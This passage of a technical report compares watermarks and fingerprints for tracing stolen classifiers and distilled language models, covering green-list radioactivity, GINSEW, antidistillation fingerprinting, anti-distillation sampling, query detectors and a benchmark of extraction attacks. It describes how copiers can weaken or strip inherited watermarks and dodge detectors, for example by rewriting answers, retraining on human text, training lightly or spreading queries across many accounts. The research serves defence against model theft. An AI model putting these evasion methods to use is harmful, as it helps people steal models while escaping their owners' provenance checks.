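An owner wants a watermark that lowers the victim model's accuracy very little, produces a strong signal in surrogates and is absent from independent models. Improving one of these properties often makes another worse. Xiao and colleagues compared five watermarks on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 that reached 93.6% accuracy without a watermark. The surrogates had the same architecture and were trained on 25,000 queries. Among the five, Blend overlays a faint pattern on the images, and the margin-based method pushes its triggers away from the decision boundary.

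| Watermark | Victim's accuracy | Signal in a surrogate | Signal in an unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blend | 93.6% | 43.0% | 1.5% |
| Class-feature | 93.3% | 94.0% | 12.0% |
| Entangled | 92.0% | 99.7% | 17.5% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.9% | 99.2% | 1.0% |
| Margin-based | 73.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Blend does not reduce accuracy, but it gives the weakest signal of the watermarks that carry over to a stolen copy at all. The entangled watermark has the strongest signal, but an unmarked model already matches more than a sixth of its triggers. MEA-Defender combines a strong signal with few false matches, but it lowers accuracy by nearly eight points. The class-feature watermark looks like the best compromise, though its inventors ran the comparison and, for their own method, counted either of two answers as a match. They attribute most of the margin-based method's poor accuracy to a conflict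 with standard training techniques.

In the rehearsal method, a higher α protects accuracy but weakens the watermark in surrogates. The method's triggers don't have to cause many false matches, since unmarked CIFAR-10 models matched only 0.3% of them.

Zhu and colleagues also found that training a model to give wrong answers on triggers makes it easier to fool with adversarial examples, even when its accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changes. They propose triggers with correct labels instead. An image generator produces pictures so difficult that ordinary classifiers get them wrong, and the owner trains the victim model to get them right. However, a better independent model might also get them right, so the risk of false alarms could grow as classifiers improve.

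Researchers have also shown that copiers can weaken or remove many of these watermarks with little loss of accuracy. A judge may therefore have to assess a surrogate that matches few triggers, where chance matches matter most. Xu and colleagues calculate that verifying a surrogate that matches only 2% of MEA-Defender's triggers would take about 193,000 trigger queries. But Yang and colleagues' unmarked models matched up to 2% of the same method's triggers. If an independent model matches as large a share of triggers as the suspect, a judge cannot distinguish the two with any number of trigger queries.

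*Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack* (Luan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing the suspect model with both the watermarked victim and a benign model that the owner trained without the watermark. Dividing the p-value from the first comparison by the p-value from the second shows which model the suspect resembles more. This is better than comparing the suspect with the victim alone, but one benign model can't show how widely independent models vary.

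Selecting triggers can hide the same variation. Unmarked models matched 0% of DeepTracer's triggers, but this isn't an independent test because the owner had already discarded every trigger that an unmarked model matched. The rate before selection was only 0.07%, so the watermark probably does cause few false alarms. DeepTracer's triggers also all share one target label, so a poor model that gives almost every input that label would match nearly all of them. One of Yang and colleagues' surrogates matched 97% of the triggers while classifying only 17% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly.

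A safe threshold for one watermark may be unsafe for another. DeepTracer's 20% threshold is well above the match rates of its own unmarked models. But in the same study, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model matched 18.6% of the triggers for an older watermark that assigns a single label to unrelated pictures. A 20% threshold for that watermark would be less than two percentage points above this model's match rate, leaving little protection against falsely accusing an innocent developer.

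## Tracing a language model trained on another model's answers

The owner of a language model can hide a watermark in the model's choice of words. At many points in a text, several words would fit, and a service that secretly favours some of them leaves a statistical pattern. A surrogate trained on enough of this text learns part of this pattern, which the owner can look for.

### A watermark in the choice of words

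In the best-known watermarking scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, the service feeds the last few tokens and a secret key into a hash function. The output determines a "green list" containing a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, so the list changes whenever those tokens change. The service then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token before it chooses the next token.

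With δ = 3, the odds of a green token rise about twentyfold. If the model would otherwise write "large" and "big" half the time each, and only "large" is green, it writes "large" 95% of the time. But if the model gives "Paris" a probability of 99.9% and only the alternatives are green, it still writes "Paris" 98% of the time. The watermark therefore shows up mostly where several words are plausible.

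Anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens. In a text of T tokens of which G are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

If γ = 0.5, 100 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 5. A passage with 70 green tokens has z = 20/5 = 4, and a score at least that high occurs by chance about three times in 100,000.

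A surrogate's preference for green tokens is usually much weaker than the watermarked model's, so tracing a surrogate takes far more text than recognising a watermarked essay. If 51% of a surrogate's tokens are green, z is only 0.2 for 100 tokens but 20 for a million.

### Radioactivity

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) call text "radioactive" if it leaves a detectable trace in any model trained on it. If the victim's answers continue "a very" with "large" far more often than with "big", cross-entropy training on those answers moves the surrogate's probabilities the same way, which leaves a trace. The surrogate learns such preferences only for windows (the short runs of tokens that determine the green list) that occur in its training text, because the lists for different windows are unrelated.

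So the owner tests the suspect model on windows of tokens that probably appeared in its training data. If the owner can read the suspect's probabilities, they feed it watermarked text from the victim model and check whether its next-token predictions favour green tokens. If they can see only the suspect's text, they prompt it and score the tokens that follow windows common in the victim's output.

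The owner must count each combination of window and next token only once, and skip windows that were already in the prompt. Otherwise a phrase that the suspect model repeats a thousand times is counted as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. When Sander and colleagues skipped some of these precautions, models not trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the text-only test. With the precautions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected.

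In the main experiment, a Llama-2 chat model with 7 billion parameters wrote 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. The surrogate was an older Llama model of the same size. The researchers varied the share of the surrogate's training data that carried the watermark.

| | Owner reads the suspect's probabilities | Owner sees only the suspect's text |
|---|---|---|
| Owner kept the answers the copier received | 1% watermarked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% watermarked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
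| Owner doesn't know which answers the copier used | 5% watermarked: p below 10⁻⁵ | about 10% needed for p below 10⁻⁵ |

The first row of the table applies to an owner who has traced the copier's accounts, so account records and watermarks work well together. The text-only test is also practical, at roughly 10,000 queries.

Unlike most of the tests for classifiers, the p-value stays valid whatever else the suspect's developer trained on, including the same public data as the owner. This is because an independent model cannot depend on the owner's secret key. But a positive result shows only that watermarked text got into the training data. The developer may have collected it from the web, or hired annotators who used a chatbot without saying so.

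The watermark is much easier to detect in the trained model when its window is short. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token windows and about 10¹⁸ four-token ones, so longer windows rarely recur in the training text. When all the training text was watermarked, the text-only test gave an average p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴ for a one-token window, 10⁻¹⁰ for two tokens and 0.04 for four.

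In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in its Gemini chatbots. A one-token window left a very strong trace in the student model, but with a two-token window they found no trace in a million tokens. A watermark that labels text well can therefore be useless for detecting models trained on that text.

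The result also depends on how the copier trains the surrogate. The figures below are for 10,000 predictions by surrogates trained only on watermarked text, and more negative values indicate stronger evidence.

| Surrogate | log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| Standard: 7 billion parameters, all weights trained | −32.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | −33.2 |
| One pass through the data instead of three | −20.8 |
| Ten times the learning rate | −58.0 |
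| Q-LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | −11.0 |

The results depended on how closely the surrogate fitted the watermarked text. Size made almost no difference, and Sander and colleagues report that their results also held for larger victim models.

A second round of training, on human-written text, can weaken the trace. In one test, it raised the p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that models that had learned to write watermarked text lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. Pan and colleagues conclude that a determined copier can remove the inherited watermark entirely while keeping the surrogate's skills.

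### Signals designed to be inherited

Green lists were invented to label machine-written text, and they help trace copied models only as a side effect. GINSEW, which Zhao, Wang and Li proposed in 2023, was designed to trace them. The owner secretly splits the vocabulary into two groups and maps each input to a number. The service then raises and lowers the first group's total probability in a wave as that number changes. To test a suspect model, the owner checks its probabilities for a wave of the same frequency.

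GINSEW requires more access than the radioactivity test. According to Sander and colleagues, it works when the owner can read the suspect model's probabilities and has kept the answers the copier used. They consider its statistical guarantees doubtful if the probabilities are unavailable, and say it doesn't work without the answers.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, keep the green lists but choose more carefully which green tokens to favour. They ask which token, if a student trained on it, would most increase the student's overall preference for green. The owner doesn't know the student, so a small proxy model stands in for it. After an approximation that holds exactly only if the student trains just its last layer, the adjustment to each token's logit is proportional to

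Δₜ = qₜ · (1[t is green] − L)

where qₜ is the proxy's probability for token t and L is its total probability for all green tokens. Here is a constructed example with L = 0.51:

| Token | Proxy's probability | Green? | Ordinary green-list boost | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.50 | yes | 1 | 0.245 |
| big | 0.40 | no | 0 | −0.204 |
| huge | 0.09 | no | 0 | −0.046 |
| purple | 0.01 | yes | 1 | 0.005 |

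The ordinary scheme boosts "purple" as much as "large", which damages the text and teaches the student model little, while the new scheme barely adjusts "purple". When the proxy model gives nearly all the probability to one next token, all the adjustments shrink towards zero.

In their main test, Xu and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solve school maths problems and trained 3-billion-parameter students on its solutions. In the hardest setting, the owner saw only the student's text and had used a proxy from a different model family. The test detected 55% of fingerprinted students in this setting, compared with 24% for ordinary green lists, without flagging any of 100 unmarked students. The true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%, and the researchers set the detection threshold using the same trials.

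At this fingerprint strength, the victim solved 67% of the maths problems, compared with around 80% with a weaker fingerprint, a drop few customers would accept. Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the answers to suspicious requests, but the copier's training data would then contain both marked and unmarked answers, and the signal weakened as the marked share fell.

ReasMark (Lv et al., 2026) is a watermark designed specifically for reasoning text, so that an owner can trace a student model's reasoning to its source after distillation.

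DuFFin, also from 2026, leaves the victim's answers unchanged. The owner asks the suspect model a set of diagnostic questions and counts how often its answers match the victim's. This needs only ordinary query access.

### Six attacks with 1,000 queries

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested several of these methods together, as part of the comparison of six language-model attacks mentioned earlier. They tested the attacks with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the victim and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the surrogate. They tested the ten defences with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen victim and a 7-billion-parameter surrogate. The copier could normally make 1,000 queries.

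SeqKD simply fine-tunes the surrogate on the victim's answers. SODA adds a second stage that trains the surrogate to prefer the victim's answer to its own. Model Leeching keeps only the extracted final answers. QEDKS uses templates and follow-ups to generate its queries from three starting questions. The other two methods are LoRD and generative adversarial distillation (GAD), described earlier in this report.

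Accuracy in the table is the average over six question sets. Fidelity is a rescaled BERTScore, on which identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

| Attack | Accuracy | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
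| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

The attacks rank differently on fidelity and accuracy. Model Leeching has the lowest fidelity because it never trains on the victim's full wording. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but only middling accuracy. GAD, which did well with 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat, has the lowest accuracy here, although it scores best on school maths.

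A more basic problem is that the surrogates seem to have learned very little from the copying. The benchmark has no score for the 8-billion-parameter model before copying, but SeqKD with 100 queries is a fair substitute because it updates the weights only three or four times. It scored 60.7%, compared with 61.1% for 1,000 queries and 60.5% for 10,000. At 10,000 queries, fidelity also fell sharply to 0.139, and nearly half of the four-word sequences were repeats. The surrogate was already a capable chat model, so these attacks had little room to improve it, and some made it worse.

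### Why the signals disappeared

Tests of the defence compared surrogates trained on marked answers with surrogates trained on unmarked answers to the same queries. If surrogates inherit the signal, the p-value should be much lower for those trained on marked answers.

| Test and training answers | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation fingerprint, unmarked | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Antidistillation fingerprint, marked | 1 | 0.88 | 1 |
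| Radioactivity, unmarked | 0.36 | 0.000000026 | 0.028 |
| Radioactivity, marked | 0.32 | 0.000000025 | 0.18 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that provenance signals don't consistently survive. This understates the problem, because no column of their results shows a convincing signal. They see GINSEW's clearest separation with QEDKS, but all of GINSEW's signal-to-noise scores were below 10⁻¹⁹, which is effectively zero.

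One of the radioactivity results is also a false alarm. The QEDKS surrogate was trained on unmarked answers, yet the test gave a p-value of 0.000000026, which an owner who trusted it would have reported as near-certain proof of a watermark. Counting repeated phrases as separate evidence can cause such errors, but the benchmark doesn't identify the cause of this one.

I don't think these results refute the earlier studies, because the conditions were so unfavourable to detection. The SeqKD surrogate trained on 1,000 examples and made about 31 weight updates, compared with 100,000 examples and 3,000 updates for Sander's surrogates. The radioactivity test also used a four-token context, which earlier experiments had already found to leave almost no trace. The benchmark does show that an owner shouldn't expect to catch someone who sends 1,000 queries. But the laboratories that Anthropic accused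 had allegedly sent between 150,000 and 151 million, and the earlier studies are the better guide to copying on that scale.

DuFFin did worse than guessing at telling the surrogates from the four control models, which were not trained on the victim's answers. On 508 multiple-choice questions, the SeqKD and SODA surrogates each gave the victim's answer about 25% of the time and the QEDKS surrogate 47%. The controls gave the victim's answer 28%, 36%, 55% and 71% of the time. A randomly chosen surrogate would score higher than a randomly chosen control only 17% of the time.

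The 71% came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the victim's own developer and generation, which makes it a questionable choice as an unrelated control. Its score does show that shared origins and general competence can raise agreement far more than 1,000 queries do. The 28% is a more useful baseline because it came from the model that all three surrogates started from. From there, QEDKS moved its surrogate 19 points towards the victim, while SeqKD and SODA moved theirs slightly away. An owner who can identify the suspect's starting model could look for such a shift instead of relying on the raw score.

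Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the copier automatically rewrites the victim's answers before training on them. With one kind of rewriting, the surrogate's accuracy fell by 0.1 to 3.6 points, and with the other by 5 to 11. Fidelity fell by more than half in every case, for example from 0.377 to 0.173. The test is weaker evidence on whether rewriting hides the copying, because there was no clear signal to remove. Rewriting may do little harm if the copier wants only correct answers, but it makes the surrogate much worse at reproducing the victim's exact manner.

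### Making answers harder to learn from

In anti-distillation, the owner tries to make the model's answers poor training material while keeping them useful to read, rather than prove later that someone copied the model.

In antidistillation sampling, the service shifts its choice of tokens towards ones that would raise a student's error on later tasks, again using a proxy model to estimate the effect. DOGe trains the victim's last layer so that its answers mislead students. Trace rewriting has a language model rewrite the victim's reasoning while keeping the final answer correct. The benchmark measured how each defence changed the surrogate's accuracy, in percentage points:

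| Attack | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine effects is larger than about a point, and two surrogates improved. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a strong effect for a simple form of rewriting. The small budget may again partly explain the difference, since spoiled answers can do little harm to a surrogate that would have learned little from clean ones.

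The harm to ordinary users is harder to measure because the benchmark scores only the surrogates, not the answers customers would receive. Methods that push the victim towards odd tokens must lower the quality of its text to some degree. Trace rewriting seems to do less harm, and the 2026 paper reports that the victim's performance stayed the same or improved. The paper also reports that rewriting can embed a watermark that is detectable with essentially no false alarms.

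Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, try to avoid any loss in answer quality. A language model picks each token partly at random, and their method changes only the source of the randomness. The service derives it from the meaning of the query and the number of similar queries the account has already sent. Each account gets fresh randomness for every query, so its answers are exactly as varied as before. But when two accounts each send, say, their fifth query of the same kind, both get the same randomness.

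In the simplest case, where every query is identical, a copier who sends 100 queries from each of 50 accounts collects 5,000 answers, but only 100 different ones. For K accounts with T queries each, Diao and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the gap between a student model's training error and its error on new data then shrinks with 1/√T instead of 1/√(KT). With 100 accounts, the bound is ten times as large.

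Real queries differ, and the same randomness gives different answers to different questions, so the loss should be smaller in practice. Students with 7 and 8 billion parameters nonetheless did worse at maths and programming after training on answers from a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model protected this way. The method offers little protection when the victim would give nearly the same answer every time, or when a copier uses one account slowly. It is also "lossless" only for each account separately, so colleagues who ask the same question from their own accounts to get a range of ideas may receive the same one.

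### Spotting the queries

An owner can also try to recognise a copier from the queries alone. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors, MMD, SEAT and PRADA (Juuti and colleagues, 2018), on batches of 50 queries. MMD and SEAT flagged every QEDKS batch, because questions built from templates and follow-ups differ from normal traffic. They flagged at most 5% of the SeqKD batches, which were mostly requests that real people had sent to chatbots. PRADA flagged almost none of the copiers' batches, and it wrongly flagged one of the four held-out harmless batches.

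Atli and colleagues' filter for image classifiers had the same weakness. Diao and colleagues add that someone copying a model can split the queries among many accounts, each of which looks harmless.

### Whether a smaller surrogate inherits less

There is no sign that a smaller surrogate loses more of the watermark, although it has less room for thousands of arbitrary word preferences. The most direct evidence is a comparison between surrogates with 7 and 13 billion parameters, less than a doubling in size. Their results differ by 0.8 in log₁₀ p, but two results for the 7-billion-parameter surrogate, apparently trained with the same settings, differ by just as much. The benchmark never varied the surrogate's size within a test, so it can't settle whether size matters.

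Xu and colleagues detected their fingerprint in student models less than half the victim's size, but tried no other sizes. Pan and colleagues trained students with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters. The two students came from different generations of Llama, so a difference in their results could reflect their pretraining or vocabulary as easily as their size.

There is some reason to expect the watermark to survive in fairly small models. Pan and colleagues found that most of the inherited watermark is in windows that are common in the training text, with almost none in rare ones. A small surrogate would presumably learn the common windows first, so it would mainly lose the part of the watermark that was hardly detectable anyway.

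The weak signal under Q-LoRA is slight evidence to the contrary. Q-LoRA limits capacity in one sense, by restricting how much of the model training can change, and it cut the exponent of the p-value by two thirds. But that surrogate still had 7 billion parameters. A copier worried about being caught would change the signal much more by training lightly than by choosing the 7-billion-parameter model over the 13-billion one, and light training also means learning less from the victim.
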